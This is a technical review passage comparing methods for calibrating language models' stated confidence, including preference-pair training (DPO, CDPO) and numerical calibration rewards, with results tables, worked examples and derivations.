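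There is also evidence that the stated confidence is what needs correcting. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models' internal activations already contain a usable estimate of their accuracy, but that models fail to use it when they state a confidence. Reading that estimate and steering the stated figure towards it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar view from training a model to be calibrated. The trained model seemed to put a signal that existed before training into words more selectively, without reasoning less accurately.

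Stated confidence leaves room for improvement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) had models rate their confidence in a reference answer and in another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The models stated more confidence in the reference answer in only 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46%, and less in 22%.

### Direct Confidence Alignment

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, take the corrected figure from the model's own token probabilities. They build each pair in four steps:

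1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and ask for the letter of its best guess and the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the guess is correct.
2. They read off the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. This is its internal confidence.
3. They copy the response and overwrite the stated confidence with the internal one.
4. They mark the edited copy as chosen and the original as rejected.

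Suppose the question is which river is the longest in France, with the options A (Seine), B (Loire), C (Rhône) and D (Garonne). The model picks B and states 95%, but the token "B" had a probability of only 0.62. The resulting pair is:

| Output | Guess | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen (edited copy) | B | 62% |
| Rejected (original) | B | 95% |

No step uses an answer key, so the pair would have had the same figures if the model had picked A with the same two confidences. The correction can also raise the stated confidence. If the model states 60% and the token's probability is 0.97, the chosen copy has the higher figure.

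Zhang and colleagues applied this to three small open models, each trained on pairs made from its own responses. The 9,348 training questions came from CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension with everyday stories, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. To limit overfitting, they trained with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. IPO pulls the difference between log-ratios towards a fixed value, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps rewarding a larger difference. They tested the models on 4,379 questions from other parts of the same two datasets and from two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

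The paper's main measure is the gap between stated and internal confidence, in percentage points. The paper reports the gap's average size and standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies between responses. A model that always states 40 points less than its internal confidence has a large gap with a standard deviation of zero. The paper also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if responses with higher internal confidence also have higher stated confidence. The table gives averages over the four datasets, before and after training.

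| Model | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.91 → 5.03 | 16.97 → 13.79 | 0.34 → 0.42 | 74.4% → 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.96 → 48.93 | 25.63 → 22.93 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 52.1% → 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.67 → 44.03 | 41.19 → 22.88 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 45.8% → 56.3% |

The method worked as intended on one of the three models, Gemma, whose gap roughly halved overall and shrank on all four datasets. Mistral's gap more than doubled. The gap became more uniform in all three models, but for Mistral and Llama this meant it was more consistently large.

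After training, Mistral stated a confidence between 40% and 50% on most questions, while its internal confidence rose, with more values above 75%. Llama's stated confidence moved below 50%, while its internal confidence rose from mostly 25–50% to mostly 50–100%. Llama's stated confidence after training was therefore close to its internal confidence before training. The method computes its targets once, from the starting model, so Llama may have learned them roughly as intended while its internal confidence moved away from them. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation. The models may instead have learned to state lower figures without learning how low they should be, since a loss on pairs doesn't depend on the size of a confidence error.

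Even Gemma's improvement is open to doubt. Both of its confidences were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, so most of the chosen figures were too. Zhang and colleagues worry that the model partly collapsed towards high confidence, which would shrink the gap even if the model were no better at judging individual questions. The rank correlation rose on all four datasets, which is some evidence against a complete collapse, because a model that always stated the same figure would show no correlation.

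The accuracy results complicate the argument for using the same answer on both sides of a pair. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 33% to 21%, while Llama's rose by 7 to 17 points on every dataset. The answer cancels in the loss, but the same weights produce the answer and the stated confidence, so an update aimed at the confidence can still change the answer. Zhang and colleagues mention wrong answers in the training pairs as a possible cause of lost accuracy, but the loss doesn't directly reward these answers because each is on both sides of its pair.

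These results don't show whether the models became better calibrated, because every alignment measure compares the two confidences with each other rather than with correctness. After training, Gemma's two confidences on TruthfulQA differed by about 5 points on average and were mostly above 90%, but only 61% of its answers were right. This is good alignment by the paper's measures, although the model was overconfident by roughly 30 points.

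Zhang and colleagues defend the target because they want a model's stated confidence to report its internal confidence transparently, whether or not that confidence is justified. They acknowledge that the method will improve calibration most when internal confidence is better calibrated than stated confidence. That varies even within a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), internal confidence at first separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did, but it did worse after a user had tried to change the model's answer.

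### Reward models prefer confident answers

Existing preference data is another way to decide which stated confidence to prefer in each pair, and unlike token probabilities, it comes from outside the model. This data has its own bias, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*.

One experiment used RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. It added random confidence scores to the responses on a scale from 0 to 10, with 0 to 3 as low and 7 to 10 as high. When the two options were the same response with different scores, reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even if the response was the worse of the original two. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models picked the worse response much more often than they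 did without the scores. A model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model through its probability ratios, had the same bias. The bias was weaker but still present when no instruction explained the scale.

Leng and colleagues suggest that a likely cause of overconfidence after post-training is that a model earns more reward by stating high confidence, whatever its answer. In the models they compared, versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly stated high confidence, while the fine-tuned versions used as starting points gave a wider range of figures.

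Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one currently ranked first on RewardBench. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a hedge to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Removing the direction in each model's activations that represents hedging reduced the bias in all five, so at least part of the bias is easy to isolate.

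The bias may come from human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that they mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. A method that relies on human preferences can inherit both tendencies.

### Calibrated DPO

Leng and colleagues' remedy keeps the preference data and adds confidence to it. For each prompt they take the response that raters preferred and the one they rejected, and make two copies of each, one with a high score and one with a low score. Calibrated DPO (CDPO) then trains on three comparisons:

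| Comparison | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Preferred response | Other response |
| Preferred response, twice | With high confidence | With low confidence |
| Other response, twice | With low confidence | With high confidence |

If $r(y)$ stands for $\beta \log \rho$, the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an output, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w^{\text{high}}) - r(y_w^{\text{low}})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l^{\text{low}}) - r(y_l^{\text{high}})\big)\Big].$$

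The first term is ordinary DPO, which preserves the model's preference for the better response. The two terms in brackets each have the same response on both sides, so they train only the stated confidence. Their weight, $w$, was 0.5 for Mistral 7B and 1 for Llama 3 8B.

CDPO requires data on which of two responses raters preferred, but not on whether either is right. It can therefore be used for requests without a single correct answer, such as how to clean a car thoroughly. For this reason, Leng and colleagues ask for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of a response.

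However, a rejected response may be correct. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same result by different routes, and the method would then teach the model to state low confidence in a right answer. To limit this, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in rating where ratings were available, and they took about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve datasets. In the mathematical datasets, the rating filter probably favours pairs in which only the preferred solution is right, so the ratings provide some information about correctness even though training uses no answer key.

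The scores carry very little information because a preferred response gets a random number from 7 to 10 whether it is excellent or merely better than the alternative. The model therefore learns from the pairs when to raise or lower its confidence, but not how often answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

Leng and colleagues applied CDPO to two models already trained with DPO, and checked the models' stated confidence against the answer keys of six question sets. As a control, they gave the same models further training with ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs, without confidence scores. The table gives the average ECE over the six sets.

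| Model and prompt | Before | More ordinary DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, answer only | 0.395 | 0.325 | 0.264 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 0.329 | 0.241 | 0.184 |
| Llama 3 8B, answer only | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.258 |

CDPO had the lowest average error in every row. For Llama, nearly all of the improvement came from the confidence pairs. For Mistral, more than half of the improvement also appeared in the control, so comparing CDPO only with the original model would have overstated the confidence pairs' contribution.

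The average AUROC also rose, from 0.53–0.58 to 0.58–0.66, so the models did not simply state less confidence everywhere. But the gains were uneven. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Mistral's ECE with the answer-only prompt rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097, although its AUROC improved from 0.58 to 0.72. On GSM8K with the same prompt, Mistral solved only 8% of the problems and still had an ECE of 0.68.

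Mistral's accuracy changed little, falling by at most 1.3 points on any dataset. Llama's accuracy fell more when it reasoned first, from 58% to 53% on GSM8K and from 65% to 57% on an object-counting task. As with Direct Confidence Alignment, training with a loss that compares confidence figures also changed the answers, though here the ordinary DPO term may also have contributed.

Leng and colleagues developed the same idea for PPO, which was their main concern. One version retrains the reward model on the two confidence comparisons before using it. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward $\hat r$ according to the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

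$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards. A response that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 below the average loses 0.8. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with adjusted rewards. The improvement was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the three figures were 0.425, 0.399 and 0.349.

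### Correcting confidence claim by claim

Both methods attach one confidence to a whole response. A biography can contain a high-confidence birthplace and a guessed date, so one figure cannot describe it well. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to list the separate claims in a long answer and state a confidence for each. It corrects those figures with correctness labels, so its results indicate how well pairs with a shared answer can work when the signal is good.

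They first teach the model the format with SFT and reinforcement learning. Then they sample four outputs for each prompt and take the one whose confidences have the worst Brier score. VeriScore, a fact-checking system, compares every claim in it with evidence found by a search engine. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then rewrites the confidences and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims as they are. It aims for a figure above 0.8 if the evidence supports the claim, about 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 if there is no support. The rewritten output becomes the chosen one and the original becomes the rejected one. For example, part of a pair about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in 1955, might be:

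| Claim | Confidence in the rejected output | Confidence in the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello. | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The training signal isolates the stated confidence less well than in the other two methods, because the written reasoning about confidence changes along with the numbers. That reasoning also appears between the claims, so later claims follow different text in the two responses of a pair, and their terms in the loss do not cancel exactly.

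After DPO, a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct claims. The update excludes the confidence text to preserve what the model has learned about confidence. The table shows the effect of the DPO stage alone on Llama 3.1 8B on two benchmarks: FactBench, a collection of questions that tend to produce false claims, and a set of biographies.

| Benchmark and stage | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
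|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, before DPO | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| FactBench, after DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Biographies, before DPO | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| Biographies, after DPO | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |

On FactBench, DPO made the model better at ranking its claims but no better calibrated. ECE hardly changed and the Brier score became slightly worse. On the biographies, where the model had been badly overconfident, all the measures improved. Accuracy also rose by 15.5 points there, which probably explains much of the fall in ECE.

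Accuracy rose even though both outputs in a pair make the same claims. Liu and Wang suggest that learning to judge confidence also helps a model to write factual text. Their procedure for producing the final answer probably also contributed, because it drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8. If the model learns to assign lower confidence to its false claims, the procedure removes more of them, and the remaining text becomes more accurate even if the model has gained no factual knowledge.

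After the last stage, FactBench accuracy reached 84.4%, with an AUROC of 0.667 and an ECE of 0.136. The full procedure also worked on Qwen3 4B, a model from another family, raising its FactBench AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661.

Liu and Wang also tried to correct confidence without pairs, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. When the reward combined correct claims with the Brier score, about 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. They attribute the failure partly to the sampled outputs making different claims, so that differences in reward come mostly from how many claims are true and little from how well the confidences fit. Using pairs with the same claims on both sides removes that source of noise.

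The comparison between DPO and GRPO is the best experimental support for using the same answer in both responses of a pair, but the result depends on the measure. When GRPO rewarded only calibration, FactBench AUROC stayed at 0.602, well below the 0.648 that DPO reached. However, GRPO had a better ECE (0.136, compared with 0.159 for DPO) and a better Brier score. The DPO pairs also contained reasoning rewritten by a much larger model, which the GRPO runs did not have, so the shared claims may not explain the whole difference.

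### One confident error under three signals

All three methods keep the answer fixed, vary the stated confidence and train with a loss on pairs. They differ in who or what determines which stated confidence is better, and this matters most when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model wrongly names the Seine as the longest river in France and states 90% confidence, with a token probability of 0.97 for that answer. In a second case, it correctly names the Loire and states 60% confidence, with a token probability of 0.45.

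| Method | Source of the signal | The Seine (wrong), stated at 90% | The Loire (right), stated at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Confidence Alignment | The model's token probabilities | Prefers 97% | Prefers 45% |
| CDPO | Ratings of whole responses | Prefers low confidence if raters rejected the response, high if they preferred it | The same rule |
| Liu and Wang | Fact-checking against evidence | Prefers a figure near 0% | Prefers a figure above 80% |

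Direct Confidence Alignment moves both confidence figures the wrong way here, because the token probabilities are misleading. CDPO gets both right if the raters favoured correct answers, but gets the Seine figure wrong if a fluent, assertive response persuaded them. Only Liu and Wang's method checks the facts, and it can still fail if the search returns poor evidence.

Evidence of better calibration exists only for CDPO and for Liu and Wang's method, which both use some outside judgement of the answers.

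## The case for training on targets or scores instead of pairs

The DPO loss does not use the size of a confidence error, so it treats a preference for "62% sure" over "95% sure" the same as a preference for "62% sure" over "63% sure". Critics of training on pairs would rather give the model a target confidence, or score the confidence it states.

### Why squared error and cross-entropy favour the true probability

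The expected squared error derived earlier, $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, is lowest when the stated confidence $p$ equals the true probability $q$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which gets steeper as the gap between $p$ and $q$ grows. If $q$ is 0.7, the slope is 0.5 at a stated 95% and 0.1 at a stated 75%, so training corrects the larger error more strongly.

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score averaged over the possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ occurs with frequency $f_k$ and the model gives it probability $\pi_k$, the loss is

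$$-\sum_k f_k \log \pi_k = -\sum_k f_k \log f_k + \sum_k f_k \log \frac{f_k}{\pi_k}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when every $\pi_k$ equals $f_k$. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.

Neither method requires knowing $q$ for a particular question. Each answer is right or wrong, and training averages over many of them. If a model cannot tell a hundred answers apart and seventy are right, giving them all a confidence of 70% minimises the total squared error. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning, with a loss that needs no target confidence for each question and no repeated sampling.

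Ordinary SFT on written figures works less well because cross-entropy treats "95%" and "5%" as unrelated strings. Suppose 70% of similar training questions have the target "95%" and the rest have "5%". The loss is lowest when the model writes "95%" 70% of the time and "5%" the other 30%, rather than always writing the average, 68%.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, got a similar result with Gemma 3 4B. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. The model got all ten right or all ten wrong on 85% of the questions. After SFT, it stated a confidence of 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 test questions. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% when it stated 5%. AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, so the stated confidences had become useful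 for ranking answers, but they were too extreme to use as probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the stated figure directly. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence $p$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

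$$R = z - (p - z)^2.$$

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

This reward might seem to invite a trick, in which the model gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence. To see why the trick doesn't pay, take the average over right and wrong outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - \big[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\big] = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

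For any answer, the model gets the highest average score by reporting the answer's actual chance of being right, $p = q$. That average is $q^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If "the Loire" has a 70% chance of being right and "the Seine" has 20%, reporting those chances scores 0.49 and 0.04 on average, while the trick scores 0.

The reward needs both its correctness term and its calibration term. A reward for calibration alone gives a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence, a loophole that Damani and colleagues point out in earlier methods. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score also fails, because an honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, less than the 0 earned by the deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties works if correctness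 has enough weight, but the logarithmic penalty has no bound.

They trained the base model Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares the result with the untrained model, with training on correctness alone, and with a second model trained on labelled answers to judge the correctness-only model's output. The last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

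| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets it did better than the alternatives, but its ECE of 0.21 was still large. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained with the reward had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

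In mathematics, the calibration reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate judge matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), so training a model to state its own confidence isn't always the best use of the labels.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* used the same reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

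### The figures a model already tends to write

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three reasoning models before this kind of training. All three mostly stated a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of responses.

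For a simplified model that chooses among fixed confidence figures, they prove that the push on figure $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing that figure, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all figures. A rare figure therefore gets a weak push even if it is the right one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, but states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the other. With a Brier reward, the push towards 40% is 0.003. If the model already wrote each figure half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

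This matches their results from training Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). For a question solved 60% of the time, a right response gets 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. They then balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

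With this preparation, the ECE of the model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both groups. ECE and AUROC also improved on both groups with four other reinforcement learning methods. These experiments all use correctness labels, but a label-free reward would have the same problem, because it would also act only on the figures the model writes.

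### Numerical targets without an answer key

Self-consistency is an obvious label-free target, but estimating it accurately for each question takes many samples. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) show that two responses per question are enough. They sample two answers independently and record 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. If the first answer's self-consistency is 0.7, the record is 1 with probability 0.7.

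The cross-entropy derivation applies to agreement as well as to correctness, so a predictor can learn from many records of whether an answer agrees with a second sample, even though each record is weak evidence about its own question. If the predictor sees a hundred answers with similar features and seventy of them agree with their second sample, its loss is lowest when it predicts 70% for them.

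The method has two stages:

1. It gives each answer a score. This can be the average token probability, or the output of a small predictor trained on agreement records, which takes the model's internal activations as input.
2. It converts scores into confidences with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. This stage uses agreement records from questions that the first stage did not use.

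Once fitted, the method needs only one response per question. Zollo and colleagues tested it on 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, each with 400 unlabelled questions for fitting and 600 for testing. The table gives averages.

| Confidence measure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
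| Binary agreement, from token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Binary agreement, learned score | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Self-consistency over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same procedure with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

The learned score's results are good evidence that a numerical target can improve calibration without labels. On mathematics, the learned score came close to the version with labels (an ECE of 0.045 against 0.038), but on question answering its ECE was almost twice as high (0.123 against 0.064). The first stage used five responses per question, though using two gave almost the same ECE.

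Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled questions, the predicted confidence becomes calibrated to self-consistency. The remaining error against correctness is the gap between self-consistency and accuracy, which more unlabelled data cannot reduce. The method also estimates confidence without changing the language model, so the model does not learn to state its own confidence better.

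*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model with squared error and no labels in the loss. A frozen copy of the model judges whether the model's answer is true, and does the same for several alternative answers. Comparing these judgements corrects for the copy's tendency to judge any answer true. The result is a target for the model's stated confidence, and training moves towards it in small steps. If the model states 90% and the target is 30%, the first step aims for 82.5%.

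For Llama 3.2 3B, ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050 over a stream of 2,000 questions, while the frozen copy's own estimates had an ECE of 0.065. Across four small models, ECE fell by 56% to 78%. But Hedna and colleagues chose these models because their self-judgements were better calibrated than their stated confidence, and establishing that requires correctness labels.

### CogAlign

CogAlign, the method that Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, propose, also aligns stated confidence with an estimate built from the model's samples. It uses neither preference pairs nor DPO. It trains with PPO on a numerical reward:

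$$R = 1 - 2\,|c - t| + 0.25\,z,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $t$ is the target and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule when the outcome is simply right or wrong, but here every question has a fixed target, so the best report is the target itself.

CogAlign's target starts from the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference answer. The method therefore needs correctness labels, both for the target and for the bonus it gives right answers. Li and colleagues then adjust the share according to how the wrong answers are spread. If seven samples are right and the other three all give the same wrong answer, the target stays at 70%. If the three wrong answers all differ, it rises to about 74%, because no wrong answer appears more than once.

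The adjustment is harder to justify when every sample is wrong. The target is 0% if the model gives ten different wrong answers, but 25% if it gives the same wrong answer ten times. Li and colleagues want the stated confidence to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief, even a false one. For calibration, though, both targets should be close to zero.

The method still improved calibration. Averaged over two familiar datasets, ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.075 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.273 to 0.078 for Mistral 7B, while accuracy stayed within half a point of its original level. Using only the share of correct samples as the target gave ECEs of 0.102 and 0.148. A third version used semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of the samples vary, and reached 0.115 and 0.154. Semantic entropy needs no answer key, but this version's reward presumably kept the bonus for right answers.

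### Replies from defenders of pairs

One objection to numerical training is that it can make answers less accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* compared Damani and colleagues' calibration reward with a correctness-only reward on Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 32.8% with the calibration reward and 40.0% without it. On a set of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% with it and 32.0% without it. The paper attributes this to a conflict between improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence. When confidence and correctness rise together across a model's responses, an update that favours right answers also raises confidence, but an overconfident model needs its confidence lowered.

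Training on written targets has drawbacks too. In Cacioli's experiment, trivia accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. When Damani and colleagues added a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning in mathematics, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT.

In other experiments, training for calibration improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues' calibration reward gave slightly higher accuracy in mathematics than a reward for correctness alone (65.3% against 64.2%). Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found that SFT on confidence figures improved both calibration and accuracy on reasoning problems. Their model learned to write longer responses and check its work when its confidence was low. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that rewards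 which tolerate overconfidence favour accuracy, while stricter ones favour calibration.

Numerical training can also separate the answer from the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* rewards the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration, so neither reward acts directly on the other's tokens. A preference pair gets similar isolation when both responses share the same answer. With the separate rewards, AIME accuracy recovered to 41.6%, and calibration error was lower than with Damani and colleagues' reward. Pairs with a shared answer also changed models' accuracy in the experiments described earlier, so the risk of disturbing answers is not a strong reason to prefer pairs.

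The stronger objection is that a score needs something to score against, and without labels that must be a stand-in signal, as it is for pairs. If self-consistency $s$ replaces correctness in the squared error, the model minimises its loss by reporting $s$. Its expected Brier score is then $(s-q)^2$ worse than the best possible, where $q$ is the probability that the answer is correct. A model that wrongly names the Seine in 90% of its samples would learn to state 90% confidence in that answer.

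If $z$ in Damani and colleagues' reward meant "agrees with another sample" instead of "is right", an honest confidence report would earn $s^2$ on average, so the model could increase its reward by making its samples agree more often. Majority-vote training produces the same drift. Hedna and colleagues avoid it by taking their target from a frozen copy of the model, and Zollo and colleagues by not training the language model.

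Defenders of pairs can add that a proxy for correctness is often better at ranking answers than at estimating how likely each is to be correct, as the internal confidence of Gemma 3 4B was on TriviaQA. Using such overconfident estimates as targets would teach the model to be overconfident. Pairs could use only the ranking, by preferring higher stated confidence for answers near the top and lower stated confidence for those near the bottom. But these pairs would not specify how high or low the stated confidence should be.

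## Can a loss on pairs set the right level of confidence?

A level of confidence is absolute, but the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of two outputs have changed relative to each other. Any level that DPO produces must therefore come from the content of the pairs, the starting model and $\beta$.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a starting model follows an answer with "95%" in 60% of cases and with "62%" in 5%, and a training pair has "62%" as the chosen figure and "95%" as the rejected one. If training cuts the probability of "95%" to 6% and that of "62%" to 2.5%, the chosen figure is half as likely as before and the rejected one is a tenth as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is log 5, or 1.61, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.182. Training has moved 56.5 percentage points of probability to figures outside the pair, and the loss does not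 depend on which ones.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Cal-DPO*, where they tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during DPO on chat preferences. The chosen responses became less probable than they had been under the starting model, even as their lead over the rejected ones grew.

The loss also determines how far the odds between two outputs should move. If output $a$ beats output $b$ in a share $q$ of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when

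$$\text{new odds of } a \text{ against } b = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds shift by 22, which multiplies the odds by the factor of 3.5 billion calculated earlier. If $a$ always wins, the factor is infinite and no finite optimum exists. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal model then gives the losing output a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. In small samples, one output often wins every comparison. If raters prefer one output 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time. When confidence pairs are built by a fixed rule, one side usually wins every time by design.

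Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to DPO maximising the log-odds of being preferred. On that scale, raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.3% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, so training keeps rewarding small gains near certainty.

The difficulty remains even with an answer key. On a set of two-choice questions that the model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time, a calibrated model would give A a probability of 70%. The table shows the probability of A at the optimum of the DPO loss when the right answer is the preferred one in every pair.

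| $\beta$ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.99% |

Only one of the six cases ends at the right level of confidence, and it requires a model that started with no preference between the answers. A model that starts perfectly calibrated becomes overconfident at every $\beta$ in the table, because the loss adds the evidence in the pairs to a starting probability that already reflects it. Researchers usually stop training long before the optimum, which limits the error but makes the final confidence depend on when they stop.

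### A model that always states 95%

The DPO loss does not account for the size of a confidence error, so at the start of training it gives a pair that ranks "94%" above "95%" the same weight as a pair that ranks "20%" above "95%".

Suppose that on every question a model states its confidence as "95%" with probability 98%, "90%" with probability 1.8% and "60%" with probability 0.2%. Its answers are right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 90% of the time on the other half, but it cannot tell the two halves apart. A researcher who knows these rates builds one pair per question, with the actual rate for that question's half as the chosen figure and "95%" as the rejected one.

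The average squared error is lowest at a confidence of 75%, because the average of $(p-0.6)^2$ and $(p-0.9)^2$ is $(p-0.75)^2 + 0.0225$. Since 75% of all the answers are right, the model is then perfectly calibrated.

Whenever "60%" or "90%" is paired with "95%", "95%" is the rejected answer, and DPO raises the probabilities of "60%" and "90%" relative to "95%" at the same rate. No pair compares "60%" with "90%", so "90%" remains nine times as likely as "60%".

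| Stated figure | Before training | After DPO (in the limit) | After squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 90% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 10% | 0% |
| **ECE** | about 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |

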